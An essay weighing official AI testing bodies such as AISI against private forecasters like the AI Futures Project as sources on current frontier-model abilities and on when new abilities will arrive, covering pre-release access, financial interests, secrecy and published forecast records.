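The best argument for trusting official bodies is that they can test some models before release, while private forecasters have to wait for the release or for information from insiders. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions tests on more than 30 advanced models, some of which outsiders could not yet use. In the United States, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the models' hacking abilities.

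Officials also have less financial interest in predicting rapid progress than AI companies, which raise money on that expectation and decide which of their test results to publish. Benaich grades his forecasts openly, but he has invested in AI companies since 2013, which is a reason for caution about his predictions. The International AI Safety Report's writers had full discretion over its content, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on the drafts, so an error that suits one company or country has a fair chance of being caught.

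But access helps the public only if the results are published. AISI says that before December 2025 it mostly shared its findings within government and with AI companies. Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a precise account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. But secrecy also means that a published outlook may lag behind what its writers' colleagues know, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

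Official bodies are not fully independent of AI companies either. AISI needs developers' cooperation to test models before release, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the International AI Safety Report. The published texts contain no evidence that a company softened a finding. Governments also have their own hopes for AI. GO-Science, for example, expects it to become the main source of the UK's continued productivity growth.

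Private forecasters have a clear advantage on dates. The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, states probabilities, and explains which evidence changed its mind. Its forecast dates are also uncertain, and it was still surprised within one quarter, but readers can see how uncertain the dates are and follow each change. No official body that has published an AI outlook since 2023 offers a comparable record.

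On the evidence so far, official testers are the better source on what the strongest models can do today, and private forecasters who publish their scores are better on when the next abilities will arrive. Company figures are most useful where an institute such as AISI or METR has repeated the test. When an official outlook and a private forecast disagree, the one with more recent evidence is the better starting point, because in 2026 a six-month gap between them could explain much of the difference.
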